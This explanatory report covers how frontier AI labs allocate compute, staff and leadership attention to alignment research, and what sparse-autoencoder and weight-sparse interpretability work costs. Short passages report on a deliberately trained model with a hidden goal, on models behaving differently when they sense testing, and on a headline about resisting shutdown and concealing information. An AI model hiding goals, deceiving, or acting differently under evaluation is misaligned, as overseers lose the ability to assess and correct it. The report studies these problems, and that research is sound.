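# Compute-limited and staff-limited alignment research, and how each is affected when lab budgets shift

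## How a frontier lab divides compute, staff and attention

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The best-resourced are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. A research group inside a frontier lab depends on the company for compute, staff, and executives who will read its results and change plans because of them. The company allocates each of these by a different procedure, so a group can lose one and keep the others. Some alignment work stops when its compute is reassigned, while other work needs little compute and stops when its staff leave or when nobody with authority reads the results.

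An agenda is a line of research with its own goal and methods, and it may continue after the team that began it disbands. Compute is the processor time a team may use, measured in chip-hours or as a share of the company's total. Leadership attention is decision-makers' time and willingness to read, approve and act on a team's work.

### Four kinds of alignment work

A trained language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts, so that a person can check what the model computes instead of judging it only by its answers.

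In large training experiments, researchers train or retrain a model to have a property they want to study, then test whether some technique removes it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described such a project at Anthropic in 2023. Evan Hubinger was working on a variant of the company's model Claude with a public goal, which the user knew, and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to see whether the private goal would survive reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of shaping a model using hired workers' ratings of sample answers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned him that ordinary training might destroy crude deception because deception is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that the team would then not know whether it had tried hard enough to produce deception. A negative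 result in this kind of work is therefore hard to interpret without further training runs, which use more compute.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, used to judge risk. An evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Anthropic conceded in its stock-market listing prospectus that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as BusinessToday reported in *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*.

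Conceptual work consists of argument and mathematics. Researchers try to work out what it would mean to keep control of a system more capable than its overseers, how a model could come to pursue a hidden goal, or what evidence would justify releasing a model.

These kinds of work overlap in practice. Hubinger's project needed a conceptual account of deception before anyone could train a deceptive model, and an evaluation afterwards to check whether the deception remained. The labels refer to the kind of work that takes most of a project's effort.

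### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that serves as a common unit of compute. Epoch AI derived these figures from the electrical capacity that OpenAI had disclosed, and it calls them tentative. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending.

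OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) organization chart for The Information. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. Reuters reported in *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. That is more than it spent on salaries and everything else combined.

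A lab uses its chips to serve customers, carry out the final training runs for the models it releases, run research experiments, and run its models for its own employees. The best public evidence on the split comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), calculated that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44 percent a year before. At least 66 percent, or $5.93 billion, went to final training runs, all research experiments, whether or not they concerned safety, and internal use, such as engineers' Claude sessions. Free access to Claude accounted for the small remainder. Anthropic has separately put the safety share of its compute at 6 percent, according to BusinessToday.

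*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the known or estimated number of calculations used to train each released model, converted it into chip-hours under assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran, and priced the hours at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They then divided the result by the company's total R&D compute spending over a period that began and ended one quarter earlier, since a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it.

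| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, total R&D compute spending was roughly ten times the cost of the final training runs at OpenAI, eight times at Z.ai and a little over four times at MiniMax. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and unreleased models.

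The error bars are wide. A single family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share, and without it the median falls to about 12 percent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound. They also measured spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The OpenAI ratio may also have shifted since 2024. Brockman told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

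Even so, the pattern matters for alignment teams, because most of their experiments share a large pool of compute with the company's other research. An experiment on hidden goals competes with one on a better training recipe. The pool is split into many separate jobs, so a manager can shrink or postpone one far more easily than a final training run that has already started.

### How a team gets compute

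OpenAI's procedure for allocating compute is the best documented. Kahn (2024) described it in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. Each team had a compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, a researcher with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond the budget. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told teams the outcome, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Kahn's main example is Superalignment, the team that worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. The company's leaders routinely refused its flex requests.

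The quarterly budget is a commitment that is revised at a known time, in front of others competing for the same resources. A few executives decide each flex request, and refusing one leaves the budget unchanged, so flex requests are easier to refuse. Teams rely heavily on these requests when their experiments grow in the middle of a quarter, as experiments with unclear results tend to do.

Anthropic's allocation seems to move faster. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described it in May 2026 on the podcast Invest Like the Best. The episode notes (*Krishna Rao*, 2026) mention daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, each team sets out what it would do with the capacity, and the group then discusses the return on investment. Anthropic can change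 the division "on a relatively short time horizon" because it runs the same workloads on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Rao also said that the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if customers suffer for it. This floor protects model development as a whole but does not guarantee an amount for any particular line of research within it.

Rao called these talks collaborative and said they were not zero-sum, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's limited supply of compute. Anthropic contracts for much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, pays more per unit for short-term additions, and says that customers regularly want more than it can provide, as Tom's Hardware reported from the prospectus. The total is therefore close to fixed within any one quarter, and an extra chip-hour for one team mostly has to come from some other use. Judging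 projects by return on investment may also count against alignment work, since Anthropic has described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to BusinessToday. However, Rao did not define return, and a company that sells reliability to businesses could count safety research as earning one.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, faces the same question. He said in an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he now feels the problem of capital allocation "more than ever" because Google has to divide up its own AI chips, called TPUs, which even Waymo, its self-driving car company, needs. He judges long-term projects by technical milestones. For quantum computing, for example, he asks when the team will have a large, stable, error-corrected unit of quantum memory. Teams that train models can often offer such a milestone, but this is much harder for someone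 working on the definition of control.

In a video that Gizmodo covered in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard for OpenAI to invest in research. In September 2026 he told Stratechery that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to cut back, and that it had cancelled the video generator Sora for this reason. He added that much of the compute behind Astra went into safety and alignment, but gave no figure.

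These statements come from executives with commercial interests. Gizmodo read Brockman's video partly as a justification for OpenAI's spending on data centers, and Rao was speaking for a company that would file for a public listing the same year. Their accounts are still useful on procedure, and they broadly agree that a small group of senior people makes frequent decisions among competing claims. The executives say very little about the outcomes. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, let alone what any single team receives.

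### How a team gets staff

Adding staff takes longer than adding compute. A manager needs an approved post, has to find someone who can fill it, and then waits while the new researcher learns the company's tools and the state of the problem. Staff are also harder to reassign. Rao's chips can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night, but an engineer who keeps a product running cannot move to an interpretability project as easily.

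Reassigning staff is quicker than hiring, and executives do it at scale. Brockman said that OpenAI moved 25 percent of its production engineers to securing its own systems when it came to believe that new models had made cyberattacks much more dangerous. He did not say what those engineers had stopped doing. Reassignment can also dissolve a team. Kahn reported that when OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024, it told the remaining members, about 25 people, that they would move to other work inside the company.

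Unlike compute cuts, staff changes tend to leave a record outside the company, with names and dates, because researchers may object, or resign and explain why in public. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, resigned and gave his reasons in a series of posts on X.

### How a team gets attention

Labs do not budget leadership attention or review its allocation each quarter. A team usually gets it through a senior sponsor with enough standing to argue its case in meetings that its members do not attend. Kahn's sources said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and then chief scientist, was the only person on Superalignment with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. If they were right, a sponsor also helps a team get compute and staff, and a team that loses its sponsor may later run short of GPUs.

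The other route is a say in decisions about training and release. Even an excellent evaluation can change nothing if the people who set the launch date don't have to look at it. Executives do sometimes act on a warning. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Executives also prioritize some kinds of research over others. After Leike's resignation, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman set out an approach to safety that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to making future, more powerful models safe. Such a preference favors evaluations over conceptual work even before the lab reallocates any compute or staff. Executives' time is also limited, and Rao said he spends 30 or 40 percent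 of his on compute.

### What moves first, and who notices

When a lab's priorities change, attention to a team's work can lapse before its compute or staff is cut. The team may take months to find out, since its reports still go to the same people and no one announces that they have stopped reading them. Compute probably moves next, because managers can redirect it within days or weeks without anyone else's consent. The team notices when its jobs wait longer or its requests are refused, while outsiders see company-wide totals at best. Staff numbers fall more slowly, through unfilled posts as well as transfers, though a resignation can be public within hours.

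## How to tell which input limits an agenda

A team uses compute, staff time and leadership attention together. The binding input is the one whose increase would raise output now, while more of the others would add little. An agenda is compute-bound if that input is compute, and headcount-bound if it is skilled staff time. Slack is the amount of a non-binding input that a lab can remove before output falls. Because of slack, the size of a budget doesn't show which input binds. That depends on how much another GPU or another researcher would add to output.

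### Fixed proportions

In the simplest case, every project needs GPUs and researchers in a fixed ratio, and neither can stand in for the other. Monthly output is then the smaller of two numbers:

output = min(GPUs / GPU-months per project, researchers / researcher-months per project)

Suppose teams A and B each have 8 researchers, and each project takes 4 researcher-months, so each team has enough staff for 2 projects a month. Team A retrains models, which takes 100 GPU-months per project. It has 100 GPUs, so compute limits it to 1 project a month. Team B runs lighter tests, which take 5 GPU-months per project. Its 20 GPUs are enough for 4 projects a month, but staff limits it to 2.

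| Change | Team A, projects per month | Team B, projects per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Half the GPUs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half the staff | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the GPUs | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the staff | 1 | 4 |

Team A is limited by compute and has 4 more researchers than it needs to use its GPUs. Team B is limited by staff and has 10 more GPUs than its researchers can use. If a lab halved both teams' GPUs to treat them equally, team A's output would fall by half and team B's would not change.

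### When one input can replace part of another

In interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, by the research organization Forethought, researchers expected experiments to hold back AI progress even if labor were abundant. But they also thought more labor could get more out of limited compute, for example through smaller experiments, better designs and fewer subtle bugs.

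Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual choice in this debate is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is labor, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing lab raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. When σ is 0, the lab can't change that ratio, and the formula reduces to fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α L^(1−α), in which 1 percent more compute always adds about α percent to output. The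 inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

If compute and labor are complements, adding labor without adding compute can speed up research only so much. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limit for fixed compute and unlimited labor, with equal weights on the two. An elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, would cap research at roughly 6 times its starting speed. An elasticity of about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) would raise the cap to about 32 times.

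The same formula gives the fraction of its output that a team keeps when it loses compute. The figures below again assume equal weights and a team that starts with balanced inputs, and so has no slack.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output left after losing half the compute | Output left after losing nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 24% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% |
| 2.58 | 73% | 46% |

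Unless the elasticity is zero, its value hardly matters for a cut of half, but it matters a great deal for a cut of nine-tenths. It also determines how much the next cut reduces output. At the start, losing 1 percent of compute reduces this team's output by 0.5 percent. After the nine-tenths cut, losing another 1 percent of the remaining compute reduces output by about 0.73 percent if σ is 0.7, but only 0.2 percent if σ is 2.58. So a cut makes compute more binding if compute and labor are complements, but if they substitute easily, the team can rely more on its staff.

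### Estimates from AI labs

The most direct estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so a lab that could easily replace people with chips should have used far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to GPU rental prices, and the slope is σ. They obtained 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

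Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. As models grow, the same amount of computation covers a smaller fraction of a frontier training run. If researchers need to test ideas near that scale, the relevant quantity is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. With this definition, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labs use compute and labor in fixed proportions. The result reversed because near-frontier experiments got more expensive relative to wages, even though computation got cheaper, and labs still shifted their spending toward compute.

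The data are thin. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other employees, and some of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs that year. If the true ratio of research to training compute stayed constant, assuming the wrong value would do little harm, since it would shift only the intercept of the regression. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

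Whitfill and Wu also report that their results are qualitatively similar in every robustness test. This is true of the second version, but the first is less stable. Its estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample is restricted to 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute is priced differently, which would make compute and staff complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

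Forethought guessed in 2025 that ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. One of its arguments was that progress on algorithms had not slowed over the previous decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell sharply. Progress should have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, because in that case hiring could not have made up for the missing experiments, but it is weaker against moderate complementarity. Forethought also pointed out that estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution, since producers have time to reorganize around whatever they have in abundance, but an alignment team that loses its GPUs this quarter doesn't have that time.

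A second method uses shares of spending. A cost-minimizing lab buys each input until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of output. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with constant returns to scale, the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more of an input then equals that input's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent and concluded that 1 percent more compute adds about 0.67 percent to research effort. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, ten times as many researchers with the same compute would then produce only about 2.2 times the effort. The 0.67 figure measures compute's importance at the labs' current mix of inputs, whereas σ measures how that importance would change if the mix changed a lot.

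Work from late 2026 has not settled whether thought can replace experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an elasticity of one half in its main example, so that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. *TasteVal* (2026) tests the question more directly, using AI systems as the researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 used compute more efficiently when it spent more on its own reasoning. A setup that cost 53 percent more than Opus 5.0 at its highest setting was 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

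Most of this evidence is about research that makes models more capable or cheaper to train, and the estimates from spending and headcount cover whole companies. An alignment team may use a very different mix of inputs and may have less freedom to change it.

### Attention as a third input

Compute and staff determine how many results a team produces, but extra GPUs or researchers can't read a result and act on it in a decision-maker's place. If output means results that the lab acts on, attention becomes a third term:

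output = min(GPUs / GPUs per project, staff / staff per project, attention / attention per project)

Suppose each of team B's two monthly results needs a day of an executive's time, and the executive has only one day a month. The lab acts on one result and shelves the other. Doubling the staff would produce four results a month, but the lab could still act on only one.

A team can reduce the attention each project needs from the lab's leaders by writing clearer summaries. A rule that automatically delays a release after a failed test reduces that need further, although the leaders must first adopt the rule and then keep to it. Their attention matters less for work that is useful without their involvement, such as a published method that researchers elsewhere can apply.

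### High cost, missing access and missing ideas

An agenda can be expensive without being compute-bound. If team B had 1,000 GPUs instead of 20, its compute bill would be much larger, but it would still finish 2 projects a month. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active, more readable features, can take a lot of compute. But a team with spare chips and nobody to study the features is headcount-bound.

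A team's spending shares show how much each input matters only if whoever sets the budget can move money between chips and salaries. A team lead at a frontier lab usually can't, because executives allocate the two separately. A team can therefore spend most of its money on GPUs and still be short of people.

Access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can also limit research. Without a lab's permission to use its weights, an outside researcher can't examine that model's internals, however many GPUs or colleagues are available. Outside groups often lack both chips and access, so the two are easy to confuse, but a grant of cloud computing won't provide access that only the lab can give.

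A team may also have idle GPUs and enough people but no idea which experiment would answer its question. More GPUs or staff would then mostly produce more of the same work. This shortage of ideas can overlap with a shortage of skilled staff, since one exceptional researcher may have the idea that five ordinary hires would not. If such a team is described as headcount-bound, it lacks particular people. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6 times.

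Cunningham and colleagues propose an easy way to learn how labor and compute combine, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their proposal concerns AI research in general, but the questions also work for a single agenda. Team A's manager would answer that twice the researchers would add nothing, while twice the compute would double output, with or without more researchers. Team B's manager would give the same answers with researchers and compute swapped. If a manager expects little from any of the three, the agenda is probably limited by access, ideas or attention.

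Managers have a reason to ask for more of everything, so making them choose between a new post and GPUs of equal cost would be more informative than asking what they need. The 2025 and 2026 papers also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would give the strongest evidence, though Cunningham and colleagues concede that it would be expensive.

### Why the label can change

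A label such as "compute-bound" applies to an agenda only at a particular scale and date. If the lab halves team B's GPUs, the team has exactly enough chips for the 2 projects its staff can finish. Its output stays the same, but losing one more GPU would lower it. If team B instead keeps its original GPUs and grows from 8 researchers to 16, its output doubles to 4 projects and its GPUs are fully in use, so a seventeenth researcher adds nothing until the lab provides more chips.

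A team can also go from headcount-bound to compute-bound without a budget change. Suppose the lab releases a larger model and team B has to repeat its tests on it, at 20 GPU-months per project instead of 5. Its 20 GPUs now support only 1 project a month, so its output halves and compute becomes the limit. Whitfill and Wu's second definition, which measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, reflects this change. A lab can therefore reduce what an alignment team can do even if it keeps the team's GPU allocation constant. AI agents that take over part of the researchers' work could also make a headcount-bound team compute-bound, because each project would need less staff time.

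A lab can also lift a compute limit sooner than a staff limit, since training more researchers takes years, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. A compute limit that lasts several quarters is therefore more likely than an equally long staff limit to reflect the company's priorities.

### Whether compute limits alignment research at all

Some researchers doubt that compute limits alignment research much. In the LessWrong comments on Vladimir_Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Lucas Teixeira argued that labs have a protected advantage in compute. He expected labs to use it for their own projects once AI systems can do research, leaving outside efforts unable to compete, so an agenda would still need the support of lab leaders. The commenter johnswentworth replied that it was "dubious at best" to assume that compute would be the bottleneck for alignment research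 at all, though he allowed that there might be an argument for it based on the compute used to run AI systems rather than to train them.

Rough ratings in a forum post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, point the same way. The post rates ten research areas from 1 to 10, with higher numbers for areas where labor matters more than compute. The five safety areas average about 8.1 and the five capabilities areas about 4.5. Alignment theory scores 10, AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm) 8.12, interpretability 7.88, evaluations of dangerous capabilities 7.62, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check) 6.75. Improving the algorithms for initial training, a capabilities area, scores 2.12. The ratings are judgments from a project that took about a week, and they combine the author's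 own ratings with those of three chatbots, giving the author's more weight.

The ratings make it plausible that alignment research as a whole depends less on compute than capabilities research does. They don't show that this holds for every alignment agenda, because each rating is an average over projects as different as those of teams A and B. The ratings also describe current research, and researchers usually propose projects that fit the compute they expect to get. A field that has long been short of GPUs will therefore contain many projects that need few of them. Compute might look unimportant there even if more of it would make different and better experiments possible.

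There is also direct evidence that some alignment researchers wanted more compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for extra GPUs, and the company's leaders kept refusing. These requests don't prove that more GPUs would have raised the team's output, because asking takes little effort. Still, it would be odd for a team with many idle GPUs to keep asking for more.

Diminishing returns to compute could support either the view that compute limits an agenda or the view that staff does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI when the productivity of safety research is uncertain, assumes that raising safety's share of a lab's compute from half to all of it increases safety learning by only about 32 percent. The model's published values fit a curve in which learning rises with roughly the 0.4 power of that share, so every doubling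 of the share has the same proportional effect. If the curve also held at low shares, a lab that moved from 6 to 12 percent would get the same gain for 6 percentage points of its compute instead of 50. But the exponent is an assumption, and no one has measured it for an actual alignment team.

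## Interpretability and training experiments that need large compute

Alignment teams seldom publish how much compute their experiments use, but research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is an exception. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published token counts and dictionary sizes, and university groups have published GPU-hours, so outsiders can work out which steps need a lot of compute and which need little.

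### How researchers train an SAE

A language model internally represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector with a few thousand entries. Several lines of evidence suggest that much of each vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a much larger set. One direction might stand for legal language and another for an unclosed bracket. The set probably has far more directions than the vector has entries, so a single entry rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover the directions.

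*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemma 2, a family of models with public weights. The researchers ran the models on text similar to their training data and recorded activations at three sites in each layer: the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP component, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, a running total to which both components add. This step uses compute in proportion to model size and the number of tokens.

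The researchers saved the activations to disk instead of generating them afresh for each sparse autoencoder (SAE), which would have meant running the model again every time they changed a setting. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

Training the SAE itself comes next. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector f(x), and a decoder turns that back into an approximation of x:

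f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b, and the function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of f(x) is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Together the columns form a dictionary, which is overcomplete, meaning that it has many more directions than x has numbers. Training lowers the loss

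L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the number of active latents, weighted by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct x from a mixture of thousands of latents that no one could interpret.

This step needs more compute as the dictionary grows, because the encoder and decoder each hold one weight for every pair of a latent and a number in x. For vectors of about 3,500 numbers, a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs about 115 million weights. One with a million latents needs over 7 billion, nearly as many as the whole 9-billion-parameter model, though the dictionary describes only one of the model's layers. Researchers repeat the training for each site and dictionary size, and at several levels of sparsity.

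Finally, researchers have to find out what the latents mean. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used a common automated method. They gave a second language model 15 passages in which a latent was active and asked for a short description. The second model then used the description to pick out which of 14 new passages activated the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not how the latent affects the first model's output. To test that, researchers have to run further experiments in which they change the latent and observe how the first model's answers change.

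### What Gemma Scope cost

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity levels are counted separately. The project used more than 20 percent of the compute it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

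The storage needed for activations depends mostly on the number of tokens, the length of each activation vector, and the bytes used per number. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 8 billion tokens and stored each number in 4 bytes. Activations for one site in the 9B model took up about 100 TiB, which implies vectors of about 3,500 numbers, compared with 2,304 in the 2B model.

| Model | Sites (layers × 3) | Storage per site | Storage for all sites |
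|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78 | 67 TiB | 5,200 TiB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 126 | 100 TiB | 12,600 TiB |

The total is 17,800 TiB, or 17.4 PiB, close to the 17 PiB that Lieberum and colleagues give for these two models. The remainder comes from the 27B model, a reserve of extra tokens, and the largest dictionaries, which they trained on 16 billion tokens. Dictionary size doesn't otherwise affect storage, because SAEs of every size can read the same files.

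Training compute depends on dictionary size. With 131,000 latents, an SAE took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Training on 8 billion tokens at that speed takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Training one such SAE at each of the 126 sites in the 9B model, at a single level of sparsity, would need about 25,000 chip-hours. Each SAE in training also needs about 1.2 gibibytes of data per second from disk, because it uses a batch of vectors, about 57 megabytes, every 45 milliseconds. The team built servers that read the files once and passed the data to several training jobs. A group with no one able to build such a system would have got much less out of the same hardware.

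Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ a second, so 20 percent of GPT-3's compute is roughly 35,000 H100-hours. A team with 100 H100s could do that in about two weeks, if it had enough storage. That would be a very large project for most universities but a small one relative to a frontier lab's total stock of chips, so whether the lab's interpretability team can build such a suite depends on the team's allocation.

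Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

### Scaling up to GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They worked in the interpretability group of Superalignment, which repeatedly asked OpenAI for more compute. Their largest SAE had 16 million latents, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. They kept only the k largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero. This fixes the sparsity directly, so researchers don't need extra training runs to find a good λ.

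"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" describes a test in which a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, but that measure compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, which is very easy to beat. Even with 16 million latents, the SAE missed much of what GPT-4 uses.

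A larger dictionary reconstructs a model's activations more accurately, but the compute needed to train it rises steeply. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grew with roughly the 0.65 power of the number of latents. The compute for each token is roughly proportional to the number of latents, so total compute grows with about the 1.65 power. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 3 times as much compute, and making it ten times larger takes about 45 times as much. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy, so a team with constant compute gets a less accurate picture of each new generation.

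Their other measures of quality, including how well latents matched known concepts, also generally improved with the number of latents. More compute would therefore have raised output, which fits the definition of a compute-bound agenda. But better methods replaced some of the compute. In large SAEs, many latents stop activating during training, which wastes compute. Anthropic researchers had trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still in use. Without precautions, Gao and colleagues lost up to 90 percent of their latents. When they initialized the encoder differently and added a term to the loss, they lost only 7 percent in their largest SAE.

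### Training models that are easier to read

SAEs help researchers interpret existing models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried training new models that are easier to understand from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

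The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, and called the remaining part the task's circuit. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string had 12 parts and 9 connections. The researchers could also use a circuit to predict errors. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, so they correctly predicted that very long lists would cause errors. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

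Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers see room for improvement but expect that such models will probably never come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way or to fully interpret an existing one.

They do suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. If an ordinary model of that level took as much compute to train as GPT-3 did, a single readable one would need between 17 million and 170 million H100-hours, given the compute penalty. That would occupy 10,000 H100s for somewhere between ten weeks and two years. Developers can now reach GPT-3's level with less compute, so the actual figure would be lower, but it would still be a serious request even at a frontier lab. They also propose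 an option that needs less compute, which is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as examples of deception.

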